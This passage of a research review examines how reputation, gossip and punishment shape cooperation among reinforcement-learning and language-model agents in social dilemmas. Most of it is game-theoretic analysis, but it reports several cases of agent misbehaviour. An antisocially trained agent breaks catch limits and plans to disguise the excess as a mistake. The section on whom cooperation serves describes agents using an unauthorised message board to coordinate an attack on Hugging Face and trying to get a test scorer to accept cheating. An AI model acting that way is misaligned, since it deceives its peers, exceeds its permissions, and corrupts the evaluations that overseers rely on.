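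| Cooperating neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1.2 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Agent defects | 0 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 1.95 | 2.6 |

An agent needs at least two cooperating neighbours, or three if its own reputation is only 0.75. This fits the pattern Ren and colleagues observed, in which cooperation fell at first, survived in clusters, and spread outwards once agents had learned to give defectors low reputations.

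Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, criticise LR2 because a good reputation increases the loss of a cooperator that others exploit. In the first column of the table, the cooperator loses 1.2 with a reputation of 1 but would lose 0.6 with a reputation of 0.

The COOPER method attaches no reward to reputation. Each agent holds an opinion of every other agent, a number between −1 and 1. One neural network updates these opinions from neighbours' gossip, and another updates them from the agent's last two encounters with the partner. A third network, the policy, uses the opinions to choose an action. Training adjusts all three networks together to increase environment reward, so the opinions come to represent whatever helps the agent decide how to treat a partner. The designer also adds a term that pulls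 each agent's opinions towards the average of its neighbours' opinions.

Groups of ten COOPER agents learned to cooperate in the donation game over six runs, while ordinary learners defected. They cooperated most on networks where a few agents have many links. The improvement in Coin was moderate. Cooperation dropped noticeably when Song and colleagues removed the gossip network. It never appeared when they removed the network for direct experience.

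It isn't clear how much of this is indirect reciprocity, because each agent remembers its own encounters with a partner, which is enough for direct reciprocity. The learned behaviour was also odd for a reputation system. When every agent was linked to every other, agents tended to defect against partners they had previously cooperated with and to cooperate with those they had defected against.

There is better evidence that COOPER agents can adapt to a reputation system that already exists. Song and colleagues put one COOPER agent among nine scripted agents that cooperated only with partners whose reputation was above 0.5. Without it, the scripted agents would all have defected. The COOPER agent learned to cooperate often enough to pass the threshold, and the scripted agents began to cooperate with it and with one another. In a mixed population, the COOPER agent cooperated slightly less with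 agents that cooperated unconditionally, since it could exploit them at little risk.

Reputation can also affect how much weight agents give to one another's payoffs. In *Emergence of cooperation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents give more weight to the payoffs of neighbours with good reputations. The whole population cooperated when the temptation to defect was low, but switched abruptly to defection when temptation passed a critical level. Cooperation also required slow learning and a high discount factor. The designer supplied most of the motive to cooperate by building in a social preference that reputation activates.

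### The gossip experiment

In LR2, judgements reach only an agent's immediate neighbourhood, while the rules in earlier experiments gave everyone the same information. In an October 2026 paper, Wu varied how far opinions travel. The gossip consists of numbers rather than sentences, and the system has four steps.

1. Each agent $i$ holds an opinion of every other agent $j$, between −1 and 1. When it sees $j$ do something good or bad, it moves its opinion part of the way towards +1 or −1. Otherwise the opinion stays the same.
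2. Each agent replaces its opinion of $j$ with the average opinion among agents within a certain distance, the broadcast radius. At a radius of zero, opinions stay private. At an infinite radius, everyone shares the same average.
3. The system averages everyone's opinions of $j$, then averages the most recent of these values to get $j$'s reputation, $E_j$.
4. Agent $j$ learns from $r_j+wE_j$, where $r_j$ is its environment reward and the weight $w$ is 1.

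The third step uses opinions from the whole population even when the radius is zero, so an agent's reward doesn't depend only on those nearby. Changing the radius therefore mainly affects what agents know about one another.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Wu divided 15 agents into tables of five and reshuffled them every round. Each agent chose one action, played it against all four tablemates and received the average of the standard payoffs (3, 2, 1 or 0). Agents always judged cooperation as good. Cooperators judged defection as bad, but defectors did not judge each other. Before choosing, each agent saw its own reputation and its opinions of its tablemates.

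Over ten runs, agents with reputations cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds, while agents without them consistently defected. The radius made little difference. Wu suggests that the reshuffling gave agents enough first-hand information. In support of this, an agent has sat with an average of about 81 per cent of the others after five rounds and about 97 per cent after ten. But Wu tested only two limited radii and an infinite one in this game, so there was no group without gossip.

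In Harvest, ten agents could see five squares in each direction. Wu used three rules for judging conduct:

- Eating one of the last two apples in an observer's view is bad, and standing next to such an apple without eating it is good.
- If an observer sees no apples at all, it judges every agent in view as bad.
- Firing the time-out beam at an agent whose reputation is zero or higher is bad. Firing at one with a negative reputation has no effect on the shooter's reputation.

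The average return, counting only apples, ended above 110 with every radius. Without reputations, it peaked at about 67 and then fell to about 50. Agents with reputations also spent less time in time-out, so their gain is much more likely to have come from restraint than from removing rivals, which produced the recovery in the original Harvest experiment.

| Compared with the other radii | Private opinions | Local gossip (radius 5) | Population-wide gossip |
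|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | Lowest | Middle | Highest, but slower to improve |
| Sustainability | Lowest, and varied widely between runs | Close to the highest | Highest |
| Equality | High | High | Lower |
| Hits on agents with a negative reputation | Fewer | Fewer | Most |

Wu suggests that population-wide gossip lowers equality because everyone can identify an agent with a bad reputation and keep putting it in time-out. The way agents see one another may add to this. An agent sees another as yellow if its opinion of that agent is zero or higher, and as red if its opinion is negative, however slightly. Suppose one agent sees a neutral peer do something bad and lowers its opinion to −0.1, while the other eight observers still have an opinion of 0. Population-wide averaging gives all nine an opinion of about −0.01, so the peer looks red to all of them.

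### How much the designer supplied

Wu did not report testing other values of the weight. A simple calculation, which is not from Wu's paper, shows how large the weight needs to be in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It assumes that the other agents' behaviour is fixed and that reputations have settled. An agent that always cooperates then has a reputation of 1. An agent that always defects has a reputation of −1 among cooperators. Among defectors, it keeps its initial neutral reputation of 0 because nobody judges it for defecting.

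| Tablemates | Always cooperate | Always defect | Cooperating is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperate | $2+w$ | $3-w$ | $w>0.5$ |
| All defect | $w$ | $1$ | $w>1$ |

At Wu's weight of 1, an agent among cooperators gets 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. A lone cooperator among defectors gets 1, the same as it would for defecting. But if it already has a good reputation, it gets 2 when it starts defecting, because that reputation carries over.

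Learning agents can avoid this trap because they explore. Suppose each tablemate cooperates with probability $q$, even if only by accident. An agent that always cooperates then averages $2q+w$. If it always defects, every judgement it receives is negative, since only cooperators judge defection, so its reputation eventually falls to −1 and it averages $1+2q-w$. Cooperating is therefore better if $w$ is above 0.5, for any $q$ above zero. If each of the four tablemates cooperates 5 per cent of the time, at least one does so in about 19 per cent of rounds, so a defector can be judged many times in an episode of 1,000 rounds.

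The true threshold is somewhat higher than 0.5, because reputations take time to change and later rewards count for less. Still, with a weight of 1, the difference between a perfect and a terrible reputation is worth 2 points per round, twice what an agent gains by defecting. As with MATE's fixed token, the threshold grows with the payoffs, so multiplying every payoff by ten would raise the 0.5 figure to 5.

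Peers therefore contribute observations in this experiment, while the designer decides which behaviour counts as good and rewards it. The agents also have little opportunity for indirect reciprocity. Since each agent plays one action against the whole table, it can't refuse to cooperate with one tablemate who has a bad reputation without also defecting against the other three.

The designer's contribution may be even larger in Harvest. Agents receive the reputation term at every step, so an average reputation of 0.2 adds 200 points per episode, well above the return from apples. The rules also describe sustainable harvesting almost directly. A useful experiment would compare these agents with others that receive the same rewards and penalties from the designer, without any observers. If both groups did equally well, private opinions and gossip would have added nothing to the group's return.

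### Disagreement and false gossip

Agents that judge from private opinions can disagree about who deserves help. Suppose C refuses to help A because it saw A defect, while D, another observer, missed the defection and still thinks A is good. Under stern judging, D will now consider C bad and may refuse to help C, and agents who agreed with C will then think badly of D. One missed observation can therefore spoil several reputations. Image scoring avoids this chain because its judgements don't depend on the recipient's reputation.

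Wu cites Murase and Hilbe (2024) for the stronger result that, in evolutionary models, no cooperative rule is stable if individuals' opinions are statistically independent. Gossip makes opinions less independent. In LR2, the designer instead penalises agents for disagreeing with others' judgements. Ren and colleagues got the most cooperation with a small penalty, weighted at 0.2 times the reward. When the penalty had the same weight as the reward, the agents did worst in the hardest dilemma tested, possibly because a judge that only copies others adds no information.

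Averaging leads agents to agree, but their shared opinion may be wrong. Wu assumes that agents gossip truthfully and names false gossip as an open problem. In Harvest, an agent would have a reason to lie about a rival, because it can fire at a rival with a bad reputation without harming its own.

A persistent liar could do a lot of damage under this system. Suppose nine agents share opinions of a tenth, B, and eight of them start with an opinion of +1. The ninth always reports −1. If nobody observes anything new about B, each round of averaging changes the honest agents' opinion from $x$ to

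$$x'=\frac{8x-1}{9}.$$

The opinion drops to 0.78 after one step and is negative after six. It eventually approaches −1, because the liar never updates while everyone else does. Fresh observations would slow or stop the decline. Agents get new observations every round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Harvest they may go many steps without seeing B do anything that counts as good.

A local radius slows the spread of a lie, although agents that move can still carry it across the map. Agents could also learn to give less weight to unreliable sources. COOPER's gossip network could in principle do this, but the term that pulls opinions towards the neighbours' average makes it harder.

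### Recovering from a bad name

Mistaken judgements and false gossip do less harm if agents can regain a good reputation. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) studies this mathematically. It tests all 1,048,576 combinations of 16 strategies and 65,536 assessment rules in Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts and games of Chicken. The assessment rules can depend on both players' actions and reputations.

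In the combinations that were both highly stable and cooperative, an agent with a good reputation cooperates with good partners and defects against bad ones, and the assessment rule is *consistent* with the strategy. This means that when the partner follows the strategy, an agent is judged good if it does what the strategy prescribes and bad otherwise. Stern judging is consistent with helping good partners and refusing bad ones, but image scoring isn't, because an agent that refuses a bad partner, as the strategy prescribes, loses its good reputation.

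The most widely stable strategy adds contrition, which means that an agent with a bad name cooperates with everyone until its reputation recovers. This matters when two agents with bad names meet, because under stern judging both should defect, and each regains a good name by doing so. An agent that defects gets $P+R$ over that round and the next. A contrite agent cooperates and gets $S$, but observers still consider it bad, so its next partner also defects and it gets $S$ again. Contrite agents can therefore invade if $2S>P+R$. This is possible only in Chicken, and not with all Chicken payoffs. With those used earlier, for example, $2S$ is 2 and $P+R$ is 3.

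If everyone is contrite and the assessment rule is consistent with that, two agents with bad reputations both cooperate, regain good reputations immediately and get $2R$ over the two rounds. An agent that defects instead gets $T+S$, which is lower in all the games Peña and colleagues considered. They prove that, among combinations with nearly full cooperation and almost no bad reputations, only contrite strategies with consistent rules are stable in all these games. The proof assumes that agents always carry out their intended actions and that mistaken judgements are extremely rare.

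These results apply to public reputations, and Peña and colleagues do not settle what happens when agents privately disagree about a reputation. The results also show which strategies are stable, but not whether agents will learn them. Stern judging was stable in the game that Anastassacos and colleagues used, but their agents still learned to defect.

Wu's rules make it easier to recover from a bad reputation in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in Harvest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every cooperative move improves an agent's reputation, whoever it plays with. In Harvest, only leaving one of the last two apples in another agent's view counts as good. An agent with a bad reputation must therefore wait for apples to become scarce near an observer, and it can't act while in time-out. This difficulty fits Wu's explanation for the lower equality under population-wide gossip, but Wu did not test it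 directly. A simple test would be to let reputations drift back towards zero over time and change nothing else.

### The four questions for reputation

The methods differ most in why an agent cares about its reputation.

| | Fixed rule | LR2 | COOPER | Wu's gossip agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges? | A central observer | Each neighbour | Every agent, using gossip and experience | Every agent that sees the conduct, with others' opinions averaged in |
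| By what rule? | One the designer chooses, such as stern judging | A learned one, with a penalty for disagreement | A learned one, with a pull towards neighbours' opinions | Rules the designer writes for each game |
| Why does the recipient care? | Partners may refuse to help it, if they have learned to heed reputations | The designer scales its reward by its reputation | Partners may treat it differently | The designer adds its reputation to its reward |
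| Why does the giver bother? | The observer has no choice | Its neighbours may learn to treat it better | Useful opinions help it choose its own actions | It has no choice, and judging costs it nothing |

Only a fixed rule and COOPER rely entirely on other agents' behaviour to give a bad reputation consequences. This is closer to the situation of agents with different owners, because nobody has to build concern for reputation into the agents. Learning is also harder, because a good reputation has no value until enough other agents respond to it.

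## Peer feedback among language-model agents

The learners described so far start from scratch, so a fine or a bad reputation doesn't change their behaviour until they have experienced its consequences many times. A language model has already learned from human writing and can respond to a threat or a promise the first time it reads one in an experiment. This makes experiments quicker to run but harder to interpret, because a model may cooperate for reasons unrelated to its peers.

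### Disposition, adjustment and training

A language model is a neural network that generates text, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. An experimenter's program makes the model a player by sending it the rules and history of a game, asking for a move and reading the move from the reply. The model may cooperate because of a disposition it acquired in earlier training, something in the current conversation, or changes that peer feedback has made to its weights.

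| | What peers change | Example in the Prisoner's Dilemma | In a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition | Nothing | The model cooperates with a stranger in the first round | It still cooperates |
| In-context adjustment | The text the model reads | It cooperates after its partner complains | The effect disappears unless the complaint is in the new text |
| Training on peer feedback | The weights | Gifts from its partner make cooperative moves more probable | The effect remains |

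Language-model agents do reinforcement learning from peers only when they are trained on peer feedback. An agent that just adjusts to feedback in its context is closer to tit-for-tat, a strategy that responds to the partner's last move without changing its own rule.

### Cooperating whatever the stakes

A model's disposition can produce a lot of cooperation before any peer has reacted to it. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this in a ten-round game with six players, who each start with 40 units. In every round, a player can pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool holds less than 120 units at the end, everyone loses their savings with probability $p$. If each player pays 20 units in total, the group reaches the target and everyone keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player keeps $40(1-p)$ on average, so paying is better for the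 group only when $p$ is above one half. Paying has no benefit when $p=0$.

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five commercial models. In groups made up of copies of one model, four of the five models contributed about 20 units per player at every risk above zero, whether or not the target was worth reaching. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk. The table gives the average contribution per player at $p=0$ under three versions of the prompt.

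| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, and only the player's own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Removing phrases such as "climate account" made little difference, but stating a selfish goal stopped most of the waste. Even with that goal, Claude Haiku and Gemini paid about 20 when the risk was 10 per cent, although keeping everything would have left them with 36 on average. When Huynh and colleagues asked separately which choice earned more, three of the models mostly answered correctly but kept paying the same amount in the game.

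The models responded to their partners, but often poorly. When Huynh and colleagues put a model among five scripted partners, the partners' behaviour explained between 69 and 92 per cent of the variation in what four of the models paid, while risk explained at most 5 per cent. Yet Qwen3-235B paid more when its partners paid nothing, even though the group could not then reach its target. The experiment had only ten games per condition and one phrasing of the selfish goal. Players also had to add up the pool themselves, so some payments into an already full pool may be arithmetic errors.

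Language-model agents may cooperate even without peer feedback, and whether they do can depend on one sentence in the prompt. Researchers testing the effect of feedback therefore can't assume that the comparison group will be selfish.

### When punishment does not help

Punishment has a large effect on people, so it is a useful test of whether models respond to peers. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) repeated a standard human experiment with Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four agents played a public goods game for ten rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and each token it contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens and the group as a whole gained 0.6. In the punishment version, agents then saw one another's contributions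 and could assign up to ten points to each peer. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

Punishment raised human players' final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens but slightly lowered those of the models at every size.

| Parameters (billions) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final contribution, no punishment | 9.78 | 12.99 | 11.45 | 15.56 | 12.47 | 8.01 |
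| Final contribution, punishment | 9.53 | 10.79 | 9.12 | 13.59 | 10.29 | 7.50 |
| Extra punishment per extra token contributed | 0.07 | 0.62 | −0.01 | 0.54 | 0.41 | −0.25 |

At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received clearly more punishment, which gave them good reason to contribute less. If the last row counts punishment points, each extra token contributed by an agent of the 1.5-billion model brought it 0.62 more points. Those points removed about 1.9 tokens, on top of the 0.6 the agent lost by contributing. The largest model punished low contributors instead. Each extra token contributed saved its agents about 0.75 tokens in fines, slightly more than the 0.6 they lost by contributing, but contributions still did not rise.

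Teo treats the targeting of high contributors as a secondary finding that needs replication, because its direction changed with model size and it varied considerably with prompt wording. The program that read the agents' replies recorded unreadable ones as zero, so the agents may have punished more than reported. All the models belong to one family, and the paper is a working draft by a single author.

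Another reason for caution may be that none of the contribution prompts in the paper's appendix mentions punishment, so the agents may not have known, when they contributed, that peers could fine them. The punishment prompt shows only the current round and says that targets will not learn who punished them. This gives an agent nothing to retaliate against, which may be why Teo found almost no link between receiving punishment in one round and giving it in the next. The experiment is reasonable evidence that these models do not punish usefully without guidance, but much weaker evidence that they would ignore a fine they knew about.

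Larger models also lost reward by punishing. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 play a similar ten-round game together, with punishment. Agents in some groups could send one-word messages.

| Return to the contributor per token | Messages | Share contributed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
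| 0.4 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 0.4 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 1.0 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 1.0 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

At a return of 0.4, the extra contributions should have raised payoffs by about 11 per cent, but payoffs fell by 31 per cent. The agents must therefore have lost far more to punishment than they gained from contributing. According to Madmoun and Lahlou, agents that signalled an intention to cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. At a return of 1.0, an agent gets back everything it contributes, so the game is no longer a social dilemma and full contribution is much less surprising.

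### Talk, gossip and voting

Messages work best when agents only need to coordinate. In a four-player Stag Hunt, Madmoun and Lahlou found that one-word messages raised cooperation from 0 to 96.7 per cent in groups of four different models, and from 52.2 to 100 per cent in groups made up of two pairs from the same model families. Reassurance is enough in a Stag Hunt, so the messages worked even though they were not binding and sending them carried no penalty.

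In a donation game, a promise is not enough to secure a donation, because the donor always keeps more by refusing. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used gossip to make refusal reduce the donor's later payoffs. No two agents met twice, so a donor could expect a return only through indirect reciprocity. After each meeting, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Future donors could read these messages before deciding whether to help.

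Without gossip, six of the eight models never cooperated, and the other two cooperated in 8 and 36 per cent of rounds. With gossip, cooperation ranged from 60 to 100 per cent, and five models reached at least 94 per cent. The averages for the other three may combine runs with very different results. Qwen3-235B, for example, averaged 69 per cent over five runs. Its standard error was 24 points, about the largest possible for that average and number of runs, so some of its groups probably cooperated almost always and others almost never.

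These results held when the prompt described a game with no fixed end. When the game had a known last round, most of the reasoning models defected even with gossip, though some of the ordinary chat models cooperated. A good reputation has no value after the last round, so a selfish agent should defect then, and by the same argument in every earlier round.

The reasoning models therefore responded to incentives much more than the models in the catastrophe game did. This may be partly because Zhu and colleagues told their agents to maximise their own long-term payoff, whereas the original catastrophe prompt gave no goal. The agents' cooperation was prosocial in its effects, since it raised the group's total payoff, but the reasoning models seem to have cooperated for selfish reasons.

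The models' knowledge of language also helped them cooperate, because they already knew what words of praise and criticism meant and didn't have to agree on a meaning as a group. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1, cooperation dropped sharply unless the prompt said which digit meant approval. The Q-learning agents that Anastassacos and colleagues trained had similar difficulty with labels that had no preset meaning.

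Gossip also offered some protection against dishonest agents. In one test, two agents always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the other agents still earned more than these two because they compared the gossip with their own experience, a check that simple averaging of opinions lacks.

Voting on a rule can help a group share a resource. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), agents fish from a lake without knowing exactly how their catches affect later stocks. They can punish one another at a loss to themselves, see how well some of their peers are doing, and propose and vote on a rule in ordinary language. A run ends when the stock collapses, an agent starves or 50 rounds have passed.

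When Gupta and colleagues removed both voting and information about peers, groups survived for an average of 16.2 rounds, compared with 21.0 across all conditions. Groups with voting alone averaged 27.1 rounds, or 38.2 when the agents started with selfish instructions. Groups with only information about peers averaged 17.6 rounds, possibly because agents copied whoever had recently caught the most. The benefit of voting varied by model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups averaged 16.7 rounds and groups of the other two models averaged 32.3. Each combination of model and starting conditions had only ten runs.

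None of these experiments changed a model's weights. Text from earlier games can also make agents less cooperative. Madmoun and Lahlou had another model write lessons for their agents after a series of short social dilemmas, and the lessons emphasised that others would defect. In the longer public goods game that followed, agents given these lessons earned 153.6 tokens on average, compared with 211.7 for agents that had played no earlier games. Agents that had played the same earlier games but received only bland advice earned 251.1. The difference between the two groups that had played earlier games came from a few paragraphs in the prompt, and deleting those paragraphs would remove it.

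### One antisocial agent in a cooperative group

Peer disapproval may have little effect on an agent whose earlier training encouraged the behaviour its peers disapprove of. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) further trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles, reports and forum threads about people who use AI. Most of these users wanted to exploit others in the antisocial version and to help in the prosocial version. The researchers then had the models fish from a shared lake in groups of five.

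The lake starts with 100 tons of fish. After each month's fishing, the remaining stock doubles, up to a limit of 100 tons. If five agents catch 10 tons each, the 50 tons left grow back to 100, so they can continue indefinitely. Agents see one another's catches and discuss them at the end of each month. The table gives the results for runs of up to 12 months.

| Group | Runs that reached month 12 | Average survival in months |
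|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary agents | 5 of 5 | 12.0 |
| Four ordinary, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 |
| Four ordinary, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 |
| Five prosocial agents | 6 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Five antisocial agents | 0 of 15 | 1.1 |

The antisocial agent caught an average of 23.3 tons in the first month, while its peers caught 10 each. When it promised to stay within a limit, it broke the promise in the following month 82 per cent of the time. In one run it took 30 tons, then agreed to a limit of 10 after its peers objected. It took 12 in each of the next two months, having planned to pass the excess off as a mistake.

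In that run, even keeping the promise would not have saved the lake. The first month's fishing left 30 tons, which grew to 60. If all five agents had then caught 10 tons each, only 10 would have remained. The ordinary agents must have cut their own catches below 10 tons, because the lake still held 30 in the fourth month. Their restraint left more fish for the antisocial agent, which took 15 of those 30 tons before the lake collapsed.

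The ordinary agents could object, but they had no way to fine the offender or exclude it from the lake. Agents in the donation game could respond more strongly, by withholding help. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected, the others helped it less and less as gossip spread. Withholding help works there because each donation goes to one recipient, whereas fish left in a shared lake benefit the offender as much as anyone else.

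The labels "prosocial" and "antisocial" describe the documents that Kumar and colleagues used, and the prosocial documents did not reliably make agents fish well. Groups of five prosocial agents survived less often than groups of ordinary agents. A single prosocial agent did well among ordinary agents mainly because it caught about as much as they did. The antisocial disposition was present from the first month, so peers did not create it. The experiment shows how much damage one antisocial agent can do when others can only talk, but it gives little evidence about whether peer feedback could train that agent to behave better. Single antisocial agents of a second model, OLMo, had a similar effect, but ordinary OLMo groups collapsed half the time even without one.

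One agent can cause its group to fail even if it was never trained to be antisocial. In the catastrophe game, Qwen3-235B often paid its share for nine rounds and then paid nothing in the last. When it played with five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which each paid exactly their share, the group reached its target in only 11 of 30 games.

### Learning to please an audience

If peers' reactions changed a model's weights, the model might learn to help its group or only to win approval. These outcomes are easy to confuse when peers approve of helpful behaviour.

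Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025), in *Learning to Make Friends*, rewarded language-model agents on a simulated social network. Each agent's reward depended on its assigned motive, such as exchanging messages or presenting itself well. For self-presentation, part of the reward came from the audience's votes:

$$F=\frac12\left(1+\tanh\frac{\text{likes}-\text{dislikes}}{\text{posts}\times\text{number of other agents}}\right).$$

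The tanh function limits how much votes can change the score. With one post and ten other agents, ten likes give a score of 0.88 and ten dislikes give 0.12. A post with five of each scores 0.5, the same as a post with no votes. An accurate but unwelcome warning could therefore score lower than harmless flattery. Agents also received a separate part of the reward simply for posting.

The agents planned their next actions using their latest reward and, in some versions, a tip from a coach. Schneider and colleagues call this learning, although the agents' weights stayed fixed and the adjustment happened in context. They report that coached agents formed stable ties resembling those in online communities. Ties and likes do not show that anyone was better off, and the self-presentation reward is given directly for approval. The result is therefore evidence of approval-seeking within the simulation,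 not of learned prosocial behaviour.

Other methods change the model or its instructions without using peer judgements. Reinforcement learning changed the weights of *Avalon-M1*, the language model whose public-goods contributions rose and fell during training, but the designer chose its collective reward. In *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (2026), which Huynh and colleagues also cite, the prompts evolve instead of the weights. Prompts selected for individual success collapsed into defection, while those selected for group success stayed prosocial. As with evolved social preferences in Cleanup, much of the cooperative aim came from the selection rule.

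To find out what models learn from peer ratings, an experimenter could train them on those ratings and then test them in new conversations where nobody can rate them. A model that has learned only to seek approval should stop cooperating there. A harder test would use an audience that praises overfishing, in which case an approval-seeking model should overfish but a prosocial one should still limit its catch.

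Avoiding flattery is not enough to make a model cooperative either. Kumar and colleagues measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, in replies to requests for advice. Their antisocially trained models were the least sycophantic on all three measures but were the worst partners in the fishery.

### Whom cooperation serves

Helping one's peers can also harm people outside the group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July incident in which OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports cases from METR's investigation in which agents gave up their own chance of completing a task, including one that ended its run for an experiment after its peers repeatedly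 urged it to. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the same title as METR's report that the group aimed to get a test's scorer to accept cheating.

Whether such a sacrifice counts as prosocial depends on whose rewards are included. Suppose an agent gives up 1 point, its peers gain 5 and people outside the group lose 20. The act is prosocial by the definition used in most of these experiments because the agents' total rises by 4, but the total for everyone affected falls by 16. Games such as Harvest and the donation game have no outsiders, so the two totals are the same.

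Peer feedback strengthens whatever behaviour the peers favour. The antisocial agent in the fishery did harm because it ignored its peers' objections, but in the Hugging Face incident an agent that ignored its peers' urging would have been safer. An experiment that rewards agents for giving in to their peers could therefore improve results in the fishery while making incidents like the Hugging Face one more likely. The experiment would reveal that risk if the game included an outsider whose losses counted in the results but not in the agents' rewards.

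The cause of the agents' sacrifices is still uncertain. The sociologist Or Rubin of Tel Aviv University, whose analysis i24NEWS describes, offers three hypotheses: training that makes models agreeable and easy to persuade, the many examples of solidarity in human writing, and reinforcement learning that rewards several agents for a shared result. An investigator could test the effect of urging by restarting an agent from just before the messages arrived, many times with them and many times without. If the agent gave up its run equally often in both cases, the urging was not the cause. If it did so only with the messages, they changed its behaviour in context, but explaining why it was so open to persuasion would require comparing models with different training.

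## Finding out why cooperation does not appear

Many of the groups described so far had some form of peer feedback and still learned to defect. The total reward shows that a run failed but not why, and each cause needs its own remedy. Two extra runs help identify the cause. In one, scripted peers sanction every defection immediately. If the learner now cooperates, the problem was the feedback from its original peers, who may have had no reason to give any. In the other, the agents start from mutual cooperation. If they keep cooperating, cooperation is stable and the difficulty is in reaching it. If they start defecting, the incentives still favour defection.

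### Whether the feedback is large enough

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an agent gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. If a sanction of size $f$ reaches a defector with probability $q$, the defector loses $qf$ on average, so the sanction deters defection when $qf>1$. The sanction must exceed 5 when $q=0.2$ and 1.25 when $q=0.8$.

This assumes that sanctions never hit cooperators. If they do, cooperating no longer avoids the whole loss, and what counts is the difference between the two probabilities:

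$$(q_{\text{defector}}-q_{\text{cooperator}})\,f>1.$$

| Chance of hitting a defector | Chance of hitting a cooperator | Sanction must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 5 |
| 80% | 0% | 1.25 |
| 20% | 10% | 10 |
| 80% | 70% | 10 |

Frequent punishment therefore does not show that deterrence is strong. In the third row, a sanction of 10 also takes an average of 1 point per round from each cooperator. This cancels the whole gain from mutual cooperation, so the group would cooperate but be no better off than if everyone defected.

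*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) uses a similar difference to define a learned punishment strategy. An agent has such a strategy only if its policy depends on whether the other agent defected earlier. An experimenter can estimate this dependence from the logs by comparing how often peers sanction after a defection with how often they sanction after cooperation.

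A forced defection then shows whether the loss is large enough to deter defection. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) applies this test to trading agents that can learn to collude. It makes one agent deviate at the first step and compares that agent's trading costs with and without the other agent's learned punishment. The punishment deters if the extra loss offsets the gain from deviating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the experimenter would make A defect once, let B respond, then replay the same moment with B acting as if A had cooperated. To deter defection, B's punishment must reduce A's later return by more than 1. Counting sanctions can mislead, because successful deterrence leaves little to punish. In the trading game, moves like the forced deviation and the punitive responses to them both became more common until about episode 18,000, then declined.

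When punishing greatly reduces the punisher's own payoff, a weak sanction can produce less cooperation than no sanction. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, placed 10,000 Q-learning agents on a grid, where each played a mild Prisoner's Dilemma with four neighbours. Cooperators punished defecting neighbours with a probability of 0.2. Without punishment, about 47 per cent of agents cooperated. When each act of punishment took 0.4 from the punisher's payoff, cooperation fell to almost nothing with a fine of 0.62 but reached a high level with a fine of 0.63.

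A rough calculation for a single round suggests why the change is so abrupt. An agent gains 0.1 by defecting against each neighbour, or 0.4 in total. Four cooperating neighbours impose 0.8 fines on average, so any fine above 0.5 deters defection. Two cooperating neighbours impose only 0.4 fines on average, and an agent that cooperated would also lose reward by punishing the two defectors, so the fine would have to be above 1.4. The same fine can therefore deter defection inside a cluster of cooperators and fail outside it. Cooperation below the level of the comparison group without feedback is a sign of this problem, although the evidence comes from one game on a grid.

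### Connecting feedback with the act

Even a large enough sanction has no useful effect if the recipient's learning algorithm cannot link it to the right act. Delay weakens this link in two ways. First, a sanction that arrives $d$ steps late is discounted, so the condition becomes $q\gamma^d f>1$. With a discount factor of 0.99, a delay of 100 steps and $q=0.8$, the sanction must be larger than about 3.4, instead of 1.25 without delay. Second, the agent takes 100 other actions in the meantime, any of which could appear to be the cause.

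A delayed sanction may fail because discounting shrinks it or because the agent does not connect it to the defection. To separate these effects, the experimenter can multiply a sanction delayed by $d$ steps by $1/\gamma^d$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, to restore its discounted value. If the agent still defects but stops when the original sanction arrives immediately, the problem is connecting the sanction to the defection, not the sanction's size. Most evidence on delay is indirect. For example, in the berry experiment by Köster and colleagues, early punishment helped agents avoid a poison whose effect began 100 steps later.

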